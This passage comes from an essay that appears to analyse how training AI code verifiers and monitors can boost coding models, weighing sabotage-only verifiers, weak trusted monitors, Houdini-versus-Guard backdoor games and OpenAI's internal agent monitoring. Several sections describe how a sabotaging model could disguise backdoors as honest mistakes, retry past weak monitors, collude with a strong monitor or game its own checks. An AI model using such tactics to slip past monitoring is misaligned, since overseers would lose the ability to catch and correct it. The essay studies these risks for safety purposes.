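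Using separate verifiers for training and deployment, as OpenAI prefers, doesn't prevent this kind of transfer. Even if OpenAI kept every comment from the customer-facing reviewer out of the writer's reward, what the model learned from review training would still be in the weights it uses to write code. Trębacz and colleagues don't compare versions of the writer with and without review training, which would show whether that training improves the code Codex writes. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have to give both versions the same total amount of training and test them without a reviewer. The small-model studies make a modest gain likely, but they don't justify estimating its size for a model as large as Codex.

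Even if learning to check code does make a model better at writing it, withholding a verifier's verdicts as a training reward would still have some value. In the study by Xu and colleagues, a model that had learned only to write tests still fell well short of one that had learned to write code. A company that withheld a useful reward would therefore give up a real improvement, though it couldn't claim that its review work had added nothing to the model's coding ability.

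Shared weights also create a problem for oversight, because the model could learn to game or avoid its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs of this but can't measure it directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in people's code. They had seen no serious weakening in the reviewer. In a separate test on known bugs, however, it found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code when they gave it less computing time. Shared blind spots could explain this, as could a difference in the kinds of bugs in the two sets.

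Singh and colleagues describe a more direct way joint training can go wrong. A model rewarded for judging its own programs can start writing empty or plainly broken ones, because those are easy to judge correctly. They prevented this by training the model's judgement only on pairs that included at least one correct program. In a company's model, the same pressure could have a subtler effect, such as favouring code that looks simple to a reviewer whether or not it is correct.

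### Separate weights, frozen reviewers and other model families

A company that wants to stop review training from improving its code-writing model has to keep that model's weights separate from the reviewer's, which it can do in several ways.

| Arrangement | Effect of review training on the writer | Main cost to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| One model for both jobs | Changes it directly | Shared blind spots and a chance to game the checks |
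| Separate copy for reviewing | None, unless a later writer starts from the reviewer | A second model to train and run, with many of the same blind spots |
| Frozen reviewer | None after the freeze | The reviewer falls behind newer writers |
| Reviewer from another family | None on the writer it reviews | A poor fit to the writer's particular mistakes |

**A separate copy** starts from the same model as the writer, but only the copy receives review training. *SWE-Critix* (2026) is one of several projects that train a dedicated verifier for coding agents, so the approach is practical. The study by Xu and colleagues gives some idea of how much benefit is lost by using a separate copy. When their combined model chose among its programs using its own tests, its success rate rose by 8.2 points on TACO and 6.8 on LiveCodeBench. With tests from a separately trained copy, the gains were 6.5 and 5.3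 points, about four fifths as large, even though the copy had not trained alongside the writer whose code it was testing. Choosing among programs is only a stand-in for oversight, but both depend on telling good code from bad.

**Freezing the reviewer** means the company stops updating it while the writer continues to improve. This protects the reviewer from joint training, but it can't undo anything the writer learned before the split, and the reviewer becomes less familiar with the code it has to judge. Singh and colleagues trained one model to judge programs it had just written and another to judge a fixed collection written before training began. The first was better at picking correct programs on all three benchmarks. A frozen reviewer would face a similar mismatch, which would grow with every new version of the writer. The company could update the reviewer on recent code without changing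 the writer, but that would again mean maintaining a separate copy.

A reviewer from **a different model family** offers the most independence, and the cross-family results of Lu and colleagues suggest that it should miss fewer of the writer's mistakes, but it still has to be good at reviewing. Xu and colleagues tried tests from CodeRM-8B, which is based on Meta's Llama, on programs from their 7-billion-parameter model. On TACO, choosing programs with these tests lowered the success rate slightly, from 24.1% to 23.7%, while the writer's own tests raised it to 35.4%. On LiveCodeBench, the outside tests raised it from 37.0% to 41.7%, but the writer's own tests raised it to 48.8%. CodeRM-8B started from a weaker model and was trained by imitating examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about model families, though it does show that independence can't make up for a weak reviewer.

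Using another company's model may also move the spillover to that company. If it trains a single model to write and review code, paying it to build a better reviewer helps that model write code. The buyer's own generator gains nothing from the training, but overall AI capability could rise just as much. To prevent this, the buyer would need the supplier to keep the reviewer's weights separate and not build its next coding model from them.

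## Verifiers that look for exploits instead of judging correctness

Restricting who may use a verifier, or which weights it shares, doesn't make its verdicts less informative. Another approach is to build a verifier whose verdicts are of little use to a generator. A correctness verifier checks whether code does everything it was asked to do. An exploit-seeking verifier has the narrower task of looking for an input or an attack that makes the code fail or do harm. If it finds nothing, the code may still be wrong in ways it didn't look for. A safety team that mainly fears harm might accept that limitation and hope that the generator gains little. How much the generator gains depends on what kind of flaw the verifier looks for.

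### Bugs, security holes and sabotage

Ordinary bugs, security holes and deliberate sabotage are different targets, though people often talk about finding flaws as a single task. An example from OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows how they differ. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a neighbouring folder called, say, "/safedir-private".

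This function has a security hole. It works for every honest user and fails only when someone looks for a way around it. An ordinary bug would be a crash on any file name that contains a space, and honest users would soon run into it. Sabotage would be a line that opens any file on the computer when the request includes a secret word. On a benchmark with only normal requests, the program that crashes would lose marks, while the programs with the security hole and the sabotage would get full marks.

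These categories overlap, though. A model that wanted to leave a way into the neighbouring folder could write the same faulty check on purpose, and nothing in the code would show whether it was a mistake.

### The case for looking only for sabotage

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 programs, of which 400 are correct, 590 contain ordinary mistakes and 10 contain sabotage. A verifier catches 9 of the 10 sabotaged programs and passes everything else. It accepts 991 programs, so the share of accepted programs that are correct rises from 40% to 40.4%. A correctness verifier that caught 90% of all the wrong programs, including 9 of the 10 sabotaged ones, would raise that share to 87%.

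The other uses of the verdicts also add little. If the generator used them to repair all nine programs, its accuracy would rise by 0.9 points. Filtering training data with this verifier would add about 0.03 points per round, if gains are proportional to precision as they were in the competitive programming experiment. If the sabotaged programs otherwise complete their tasks, they would count as successes on a benchmark, so blocking nine of them would lower the measured success rate from 41.0% to 40.5%.

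This result depends on sabotage being rare. If 300 of the 600 wrong programs were sabotaged, catching 90% of the sabotaged ones would raise accuracy to about 55%. A company would presumably stop using a generator that sabotaged so often, so the more important assumption is that the verifier ignores ordinary mistakes. The table keeps sabotage at 10 programs and varies how many of the 590 ordinary failures the verifier also catches.

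| Ordinary failures caught | Sabotage stopped | Accuracy among accepted code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40.4% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 90% | 42.9% | 2.9 points |
| 50% | 90% | 57.5% | 17.5 points |
| 80% | 90% | 77.1% | 37.1 points |

The verifier can catch only 15 of the 590 before the gain passes one point, and 102 before it passes five.

A capable saboteur can force the verifier into the lower rows of this table by disguising sabotage as honest mistakes. Suppose that five of the ten sabotaged programs contain an obvious secret trigger and the other five contain what looks like an honest mistake. A verifier that catches only the obvious ones stops half the sabotage. To stop nine in ten again, it has to catch four of the five disguised programs. If it can't tell those from ordinary mistakes, it will also catch about 80% of the ordinary failures, which makes it effectively a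 correctness verifier and raises the gain from 0.4 points to 37.

If the verifier wrongly flags 1% of the 990 programs that contain no sabotage, overseers get about ten false alarms along with nine real cases. These false alarms add nothing to capability as long as the verifier flags correct and buggy programs at the same rate. But the rarer sabotage is, the more of their time overseers spend on code that contains no sabotage. With one sabotaged program in 1,000 instead of ten, they would get about ten false alarms for each real case.

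### Learning from planted bugs

To train a verifier to find sabotage, a company needs examples. Real ones are scarce, but it can have people plant faults instead. OpenAI did something similar in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code, though the purpose was to help people grade ChatGPT's answers, not to catch saboteurs.

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. It also asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings for reinforcement learning. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's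 critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Most of CriticGPT's training examples had planted bugs, yet it also got better at finding natural ones, which is a problem for anyone hoping to keep a verifier narrow. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time, it caught more natural errors and made fewer spurious complaints. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any planted bugs, and these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The planted bugs were meant to pass for honest mistakes, so the experiment suggests that practice on disguised sabotage would also help a verifier find natural bugs, but it doesn't show the same for practice on obvious secret triggers.

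The team also trained separate models to detect whether someone had tampered with code. Small models did poorly, and performance improved steadily with size. A verifier that reports only planted faults may therefore need a larger model than one that reports every fault it finds.

The study did not use CriticGPT's critiques to train a code-writing model. The team assumed that contractors who caught more bugs would produce data that made models better, but this would have been expensive to test. The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. A company that corrected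 those answers would be using an oversight tool to improve its training data.

Planted faults can be useful without any training. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets two AI agents against each other. One changes single lines of a program in ways the current tests miss, and the other writes new tests to expose the changes. The resulting tests detected real faults in Java projects at a rate 8.56% higher than the best earlier method based on language models. The researchers used the tests to check existing software, not to train code writers. Their method relies on an old hypothesis in software testing that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch complicated ones. It also treats the starting program as correct, so it could miss sabotage that was already there.

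### Searching for counterexamples

Other exploit-seeking verifiers look for a counterexample, a valid input on which a program gives the wrong result. Language models were bad at this in early 2025. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 324 subtly wrong programs from the contest website Codeforces, asking them to write code that would produce a counterexample for each. The researchers had removed programs that randomly generated inputs could break. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on about 9%, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. Showing it a correct solution hardly helped. The researchers did not use the counterexamples to select or train models that write code.

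This fits the evidence that training a model to write code does little to improve its ability to check code. Two later projects trained models directly to find flaws.

*ATGen* trains a test writer on programs that its current tests fail to break. Whenever the test writer breaks a program, the system samples new ones from GPT-4o-mini until one passes the latest test but fails a set of human-written tests, or until the system reaches a limit. GPT-4o-mini doesn't learn during this process. The researchers could have asked it to write bugs designed to evade the tests, which would have been closer to sabotage, but they worried that the test writer would learn to spot artificial flaws instead of realistic ones.

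The trained test writer produced a correct test that broke the program 37.0% of the time, compared with 16.2% for UTGen, an earlier model trained by imitation. The contest contributed only about 3 points of this, since a version trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs reached 34.0%. The researchers then reused the tests in both ways that an oversight team might want to avoid. When they used the tests to choose among candidate programs, 35.0% of the chosen programs were correct, compared with 30.7% when they used UTGen's tests. Using the tests as a reward also produced a better code writer than using tests from two other generators.

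Xu and colleagues divide the training into two stages. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if its expected output matches that of a known correct solution. In the second, a particular wrong program that the model recently wrote must also fail the test. Starting with the second stage didn't work for the smaller model, because it almost never earned a reward. The researchers used the finished tests to choose among programs but not to reward the code writer, which learned from the dataset's own tests.

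They also derived a limit on how often this kind of selection goes wrong. Suppose there are *N* candidate programs, at least one of them correct, and *K* independent tests. Let *α* be the share of tests that expect a wrong answer, and *δ* the share that expect the right answer and expose a given wrong program, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to expose. If *δ* is greater than *α*, and the system picks the program that passes the most tests, then

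chance of picking a wrong program ≤ (*N* − 1) × e^(−*K*(*δ* − *α*)²/2)

With 16 candidates and a difference of 0.3 between *δ* and *α*, 160 tests bring the limit down to about 1%. With the 16 tests the researchers used in their main experiment on one benchmark, the formula gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing. Real tests also aren't fully independent. Still, the formula shows that a fairly weak bug finder can become a strong selector if it is run often enough. A verifier that looks only for sabotage has a *δ* of zero for ordinary wrong programs, so repeating it won't help it choose among them.

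*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attacks one program at a time. The agent reads the program, runs small experiments on it and then writes code that generates an input meant to make it fail. It might look for a number too large for the program to store, or a case that makes the program run out of time. The agent doesn't have to know the right answer to its own test, because a trusted solution supplies it. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the underlying model, the agent broke 65% of a set of wrong programs that had passed an existing test suite, and 24% with the model's reasoning switched off.

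That is far from 9%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Sinha and colleagues prioritized programs that had passed all the official contest tests, while CodeHacker targeted programs that had failed them.

### Counterexamples as training examples

A counterexample that exposes a subtle bug is also an excellent training example. It shows exactly where the generator's program fails, and adding it to a test suite stops training from rewarding other programs with the same fault. So a verifier that finds subtle bugs should boost AI capability about as much as a correctness verifier does.

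CodeHacker's results support this. On contest problems that accept more than one answer, adding its attacks to the existing tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 84% to 96%, and almost as many correct programs passed as before. If a generator is right 40% of the time, the share of accepted programs that are correct would rise from about 80% to 94%. The improvement might be smaller on new programs, because the attacks were aimed at programs in the same collection used to measure these results.

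Shi and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the two sets of tests as the reward and measured its success on 287 problems from a different contest site. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Easy (67) | Medium (68) | Hard (152) | Total (287) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61 | 43 | 18 | 122 |
| Trained with the existing tests | 63 | 40 | 23 | 126 |
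| Trained with CodeHacker's attacks added | 63 | 45 | 26 | 134 |

The attacks increased the training gain from 4 problems to 12. The difference of eight problems could partly be luck, but its direction is consistent with *ATGen* and with the evidence that more precise filters make better training data.

Counterexamples are also hard to withhold, because they remain useful without the verifier that found them. When a programmer fixes a bug, it is good practice to save the failing input as a permanent test so that the bug can't return unnoticed. Anyone who later trains a model against that test suite benefits from the verifier's work, even without access to the verifier. A company could forbid saving these inputs, but its software would be less reliable.

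There is some evidence that learning to attack code improves a model's own coding less than it improves the usefulness of its tests. Xu and colleagues compared their full method, which includes an attack stage, with a version that used the same computing power but rewarded tests only for being correct, never for breaking a program. Both versions also learned to write code. The 7-billion-parameter models solved almost the same share of problems at the first attempt, 24.1% with the attack stage and 24.2% without it. When choosing among 16 programs, adding the models' tests to one public test per problem raised the success rate by 3.1 points with the attack stage and 0.9 points without it.

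If that holds more widely, working out correct answers does more to teach a model to write code than attacking programs does. A verifier that looks for harm often doesn't need the correct answers. When a program opens a file outside its permitted folder, the verifier can detect the violation without knowing what the program should have returned. For ordinary bugs, not knowing the correct answer is an obstacle. In one version of *ATGen*, 63% of the inputs would have exposed the bug if paired with the right answer, but the model produced a correct test that the program failed only 30% of the time.

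Training a model to find security holes might teach it less about programming than training it to judge correctness. Fixing the holes it finds would barely change the score on a benchmark that tests only normal requests, but customers would still value the safer code. A company that measured spillover only by benchmark scores would therefore record almost none, even as its coding product became noticeably better.

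### Flaw-finding as a dangerous capability

Looking for security holes has a more serious drawback, because anyone with a tool that finds them can use it to attack other people's software. McAleese and colleagues raised this in 2024, but didn't think CriticGPT was good enough to change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026, that reassurance no longer applied to the strongest models.

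Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a mathematical weakness that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

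This is also a good example of oversight. No one had deployed HAWK, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack before publishing it. The designers withdrew the scheme from consideration, and Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, argues that the evaluation process worked as it should. But someone else could have run the same search and kept the result secret until people were relying on HAWK. Anthropic says that researchers still have to work out what to do if a model finds a weakness in a system already in use.

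HAWK is a mathematical design, not a program, but Anthropic reports that the same model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost all the software it was pointed at. Britain's AI Security Institute found in controlled tests that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to do so. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Progress in general capability can therefore produce a strong exploit finder even if no safety team sets out to build one, which weakens the case against using such models for defence.

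Anthropic responded by limiting access to the model. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported that a select group of technology and security companies could test it before similar models became public, which gave them a chance to fix their own software first. Everyone else had to wait, including people who might have used the model to check AI-written code. Such a limit also does little about spillover inside the company that owns the model, where the people who train coding models may have access.

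A verifier that only detects sabotage is much less useful for attacking ordinary software, because most of that software has no planted trigger to find. It could still help a saboteur, who could use it to test versions of a backdoor until one passed. Its owner would have to keep it away from the models whose code it checks and limit how often they can submit code.

### How narrow the target must be

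For a verifier to help with oversight without boosting capability, it has to flag programs with ordinary bugs at nearly the same rate as correct ones. If it flags 5% of each, the share of correct programs among the rest is unchanged. A safety team can measure these rates before using a verifier by running it on three sets of programs: correct ones, ones with ordinary mistakes and ones with planted sabotage.

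A verifier with a target that narrow could probably still catch some sabotage. While building their benchmark, Sinha and colleagues found 21 contest entries deliberately written to give a wrong answer only when the input contained one specific, unlikely number. The contestants may have been baiting rivals, who earn points for breaking other people's programs. An expert identified these entries by reading the code, and the researchers expected a language model to do the same easily because the malicious parts were so obvious. They removed the 21 entries, and the best models could break only about 9% of the remaining 324 ordinary wrong programs. A verifier that spotted obvious triggers and did no better than those models on everything else would stop a lot of crude sabotage and add less than 3 points of accuracy in the example.

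That verifier would miss a saboteur who wrote the faulty "/safedir" check on purpose. If the safety team widens the target to include the check, the verifier will also flag the code of the many models and people who write it by accident, and it becomes a general security reviewer. To flag only the deliberate cases, it would need evidence from outside the code, such as the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

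A company could instead tell a model that is good at finding every kind of flaw to report only suspected sabotage. But as with OpenAI's code reviewer, changing the instructions would make the model report other flaws too, so the company would have to guard it as strictly as it would guard a correctness verifier.

The separation between oversight and capability is therefore convincing for rare sabotage that looks different from an honest mistake, provided the verifier's wider skills remain inaccessible. For security holes, spillover may look small on benchmarks, but the verifier could be used in attacks and its findings improve the product. For ordinary bugs there is no useful separation, because the generator can learn to avoid every failure the verifier finds.

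## Using weaker models as code monitors

A safety team that can't make its verifier narrow enough could make it weaker instead. A trusted monitor is a model that its overseers judge unlikely to work against them, usually because it is weaker than the model whose code it checks and so less able to plan and hide a deception. A monitor as capable as the model that wrote the code might share any bad aims that model has and let sabotaged code through.

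A weaker monitor might also let a company oversee a generator while gaining hardly any capability, because a monitor that codes worse than the generator should be of little use for training it.

### What a weak monitor gives up

Suppose a generator writes 100 programs, of which 70 are correct. The table compares three monitors that each accept 90% of the correct programs and differ only in how many incorrect ones they accept.

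| Monitor | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Acceptance precision | Verifier gain | Wrong code stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 63 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 78% | 8 points | 40% |
| Medium | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 88% | 18 points | 70% |
| Strong | 63 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 95% | 25 points | 90% |

The weak monitor adds much less capability than the strong one, but it also lets through six times as many wrong programs. It adds about 30% less capability for each wrong program it stops, though this advantage matters little if the generator can retry. If each attempt is independent, a saboteur with three attempts has a 94% chance of getting a wrong program past the weak monitor, compared with 27% for the strong one.

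A weak monitor offers more oversight for the capability it adds if it is better at spotting the harm that matters than at judging correctness in general. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 programs, of which 700 are correct, 290 contain ordinary mistakes and 10 contain sabotage. A monitor that is weak on ordinary mistakes but catches nine of the ten sabotaged programs stops as much sabotage as the strong monitor, while its capability gain is still only about 8 points, a third of the strong monitor's. Such a monitor is a looser version of the sabotage-only verifier, and it has the same problem with sabotage that looks like an honest mistake.

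A company can also make up for a monitor's weakness by combining several monitors. If nine weak monitors made independent errors, accepting only programs that at least eight of them accept would let through 77% of correct programs and 7% of wrong ones. That is a gain of 26 points, slightly more than the strong monitor's. Real monitors' errors overlap, as Iyengar found with AI judges, so the gain would be smaller. On reasoning and mathematics tasks, though, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that combining weak verifiers brought a system of 8-billion-parameter models within 1.6% of 70-billion-parameter models that chose their answers by majority vote. The generator in that system was also small, so the study didn't test weak models checking a strong one.

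Spillover is likely to be larger when the monitor is stronger than the model it checks. In one experiment in *Variation in Verification* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B wrote 64 solutions to each of 181 mathematics problems, and GPT-4o judged them. The pair did as well as GPT-4o did alone, and GPT-4o processed 193 tokens per problem instead of 483. A company that uses its best model to check its cheapest agents may therefore make those agents much more capable.

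### A small verifier for larger agents

Even a verifier much smaller than the agent it checks can add some capability. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to check two coding agents, MiniMax-M2.7, which is much larger than the verifier, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The small model scores each of the agent's actions, such as editing a file or running a test, before the agent takes it. If the score is high, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows results on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to the same agent working alone and exclude the cost of running the small model.

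| Who chose the actions | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks resolved | MiniMax-M2.7: cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks resolved | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Trained small model, at selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |
| Untrained small model, at selected steps | 76.9% | 1.20× | 73.6% | 1.17× |
| Untrained small model, at every step | 76.4% | 2.26× | 72.5% | 2.03× |
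| The agent's own model, at every step | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |

The trained verifier raised each agent's score by about 1.7 points, or eight or nine more repairs out of 500. That gain isn't much larger than the variation between runs of MiniMax-M2.7 without a verifier, which was about 1.4 points. Zou and colleagues also used 202 tasks from the same benchmark to choose the score that triggers a check, which may have inflated the gain for MiniMax-M2.7. But they didn't tune that score again for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all four versions of the small verifier improved both agents.

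Zou and colleagues trained the verifier on 30,000 actions that GPT-5.6 had scored, so some of its judgement came from a far more capable model. But the untrained version produced most of the gain for both agents, so a small model can improve a larger agent's work even without that training. The experiment didn't include a version that chose among the alternatives at random, so some of the improvement may come simply from proposing more actions.

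A stronger judge helped only a little more. MiniMax-M2.7 resolved 68.5% of the 202 tasks alone, 72.0% when the small model both decided when to check and picked the action, and 73.3% when the small model decided when to check but MiniMax-M2.7 picked the action. The 1.3-point difference between the last two results is well within the noise.

A perfect verifier choosing among three complete attempts would have raised MiniMax-M2.7 to 82.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 80.6%. The small verifier achieved roughly a quarter of that gain for MiniMax and a fifth for DeepSeek, but it cost much less than running three attempts.

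The capability spillover here is modest, but SWE-VERIFIER scores whether an action is likely to move a repair forward and isn't a safety monitor. Zou and colleagues didn't test it on planted sabotage. A small model trained to look for harm might add less capability, but it might also miss most of the harm.

### Finding hidden backdoors

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games to study how well weak models find deliberate harm. In each game, one language model (the "Houdini") tries to escape oversight and another (the "Guard") tries to stop it.

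In the coding game, the Houdini must hide a backdoor in a Python program that solves a competition problem. The Guard reads the code with its comments removed and decides whether it looks malicious. The Houdini wins if the altered program still passes the original tests, gives a wrong output on an input the Houdini chose, and doesn't look malicious to the Guard.

Engels and colleagues paired every Guard with every Houdini and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

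chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard wins half the time against a Houdini with the same rating, 24% of the time against one rated 200 points higher, and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Each model has separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers.

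More capable models were better in both roles, but the Houdini rating rose steeply with capability while the Guard rating barely rose. Engels and colleagues estimate from these trends that oversight would succeed only 10.0% of the time when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general capability. That estimate allows for nested oversight, in which a weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to monitor an even stronger one. In the coding game, two steps helped only within a limited range of capability gaps.

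The 10% figure is a projection, and it is much worse than any result from the games. Even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards.

The stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. Suppose a Guard catches 60% of working backdoors, whoever wrote them. If a weak Houdini produces a working backdoor in 40% of its attempts, the Guard wins 84% of the games. If a strong Houdini produces one in 90% of its attempts, the Guard wins only 64% and more sabotage gets through, even though the Guard is just as good at detecting it.

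These results are fairly encouraging for the use of weak monitors. If a much more capable Guard is only slightly better at finding backdoors, a company that chooses a weaker one will miss few additional backdoors. Skill at judging correctness seems to depend more on capability. Song and colleagues found that verifiers helped more on mathematics problems as they became more capable. A weak monitor could therefore keep most of the safety benefit while avoiding much of the spillover into AI capability.

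However, the backdoors only had to pass automated tests, and Engels and colleagues say they were often obvious to humans. Real attacks can be spread over several files or depend on subtle interactions between programs. The models were also following instructions to misbehave and had no training in deception. One backdoor by GPT-4o got past all but three of the Guards, so even in this game a subtle attack could defeat most monitors. A strong monitor may have a much larger advantage when attacks are harder to see.

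### Giving a reviewer less time

A company can also weaken a monitor by limiting the number of tokens it can use. Trębacz and colleagues did this to OpenAI's code reviewer in the test described earlier, which used bugs that a previous reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The reviewer found many of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used. As this budget shrank, the share of bugs it found fell faster on Codex's code than on people's.

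If that pattern holds more widely, cutting the monitor's budget does the most harm when it reviews AI-written code, which is what overseers most need to check. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a smaller model, because the reviewer was the same model at every budget. It also counted only already known problems, not any new ones the reviewer found with more time, so a larger budget may help more than the test suggests.

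The extra budget mostly made the reviewer better calibrated and reduced its false alarms, so a small budget is a poor way to limit spillover. Suppose that cutting the strong monitor's budget lowers the share of correct programs it accepts from 90% to 70%, while it still accepts 10% of wrong ones. False alarms triple, from 7 to 21 per 100 programs, but the gain falls only from 25 points to 24. People would have to check many more good programs, and a generator that could keep trying would do almost as well as before.

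### Why OpenAI uses a strong monitor

OpenAI monitors its internal coding traffic with a frontier reasoning model rather than a weaker one. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that the model covers about 99.9% of this traffic and reviews the work about 30 minutes later. Actual coverage may have been lower. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, examined the system as it stood up to July 21, and Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the resulting estimate as roughly 75% to 94%.

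OpenAI has since expanded the system, which it described in October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The monitors now cover all internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language summary, *OpenAI*.

The main reason to use a strong model as a monitor is that it catches more. OpenAI tried building monitors on each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna). Diario TI reports that monitors based on Sol, the largest, caught significantly more cases than those based on the other two. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from instructions it had tuned for Sol, and Diario TI notes that the company did not publish the detection rates. Still, the difference must matter to OpenAI, because Sol costs five times as much as Luna, according to the prices in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*.

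Another reason is that too few people are available to check what a monitor flags. Help Net Security reports that staff at Anthropic, which also has a layered monitoring system, read roughly thirty summaries a week. If a company reviewed that many but ran 100,000 agent sessions a week, a monitor that raised false alarms on 1% of them would produce about 1,000 false alarms, far more than its staff would read. False alarms are why OpenAI can't keep urgent alerts on around the clock for every kind of work.

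OpenAI's system still uses weaker detectors as a first screen. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible even if they raise many false alarms. A more capable model then reviews everything they flag and a random 5% of what they don't. An AI agent investigates further before the system alerts a person. The random sample helps catch kinds of misbehaviour that the classifiers have never encountered. If the classifiers missed the same new kind 50 times, there would be a 92% chance that the more capable model reviewed at least one of those cases.

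This arrangement uses detectors that need little compute, in a role where their false alarms waste only computing time. A strong model judges each suspicious case, so the detectors don't serve as trusted monitors.

### Whether a strong monitor can be trusted

A strong monitor could be untrustworthy in the same way as the agent it watches. OpenAI saw little sign of this problem in its early results. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which is reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests by staff. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently.

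These results are reassuring about careless or overeager agents, but much less so about collusion, since a monitor that was colluding with the agents would also report no scheming. The monitor's agreement with employees' reports is a weak check, because employees are most likely to notice the obvious cases.

Even so, a weak monitor is the better choice on detection alone only if the strong one is quite likely to collude with the generator. Suppose the strong monitor catches 90% of sabotage if it is honest and none if it colludes, while the weak monitor always catches 40%. The strong monitor catches more on average unless the chance of collusion is above about 56%. A company that worries most about the worst case might still prefer the weak monitor, because its detection rate never drops to zero.

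The company could also run both monitors and investigate whatever either one flags. If their misses were independent, the pair would catch 94% of sabotage when the strong monitor was honest and 40% when it wasn't. False alarms would nearly double, from 10% of correct programs to 19%. A weak monitor is more useful alongside a strong one than as a replacement, since it has to catch only some of what a dishonest strong monitor would let through.

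### Spillover from a strong monitor

OpenAI has little reason to choose a weaker monitor for fear that a stronger one would teach the generator too much. It already owns the strong model, so using that model as a monitor doesn't create a new capability. The monitors also look for deception, unauthorised actions and tampering with evaluations, so their verdicts contain much less information about ordinary bugs than a code reviewer's would.

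Diario TI reports that when a training attempt triggers a monitor, OpenAI also keeps the attempt in training and leaves its reward unchanged. The main purpose, as with Google's similar policy, is to avoid teaching models to hide their misbehaviour. The rule also keeps the generator from learning from the monitor's verdicts, which limits spillover without making the monitor worse.

A team that chooses a weak monitor has to plan for the generator to improve. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies safety methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One hazard it identifies is that the company's safeguards don't match the capability of its deployed model. The paper concludes that safeguards should match or exceed the model's capability and autonomy at all times.

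A trusted monitor that is never updated will fall behind the models it monitors, just as a frozen reviewer does. Replacing it with a stronger model restores some of the ability to detect harm, but the company then has to establish again that the monitor can be trusted. The safeguards as a whole can keep up even if the monitor doesn't, because some of them can contain an agent without judging whether its code is correct. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing and safeguards that block actions alongside monitoring.

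## Formal verifiers as safety assurance and as reward

A proof checker avoids the choice between a weak monitor that misses harm and a strong one that might collude with the generator. It is an ordinary program with no aims of its own, yet it can check the work of a model far more capable than the people overseeing it. Unless the checker has bugs, it accepts a program only if the program meets its specification on every input. This makes it useful both to overseers and to anyone training a coding model.

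### One function and its proof

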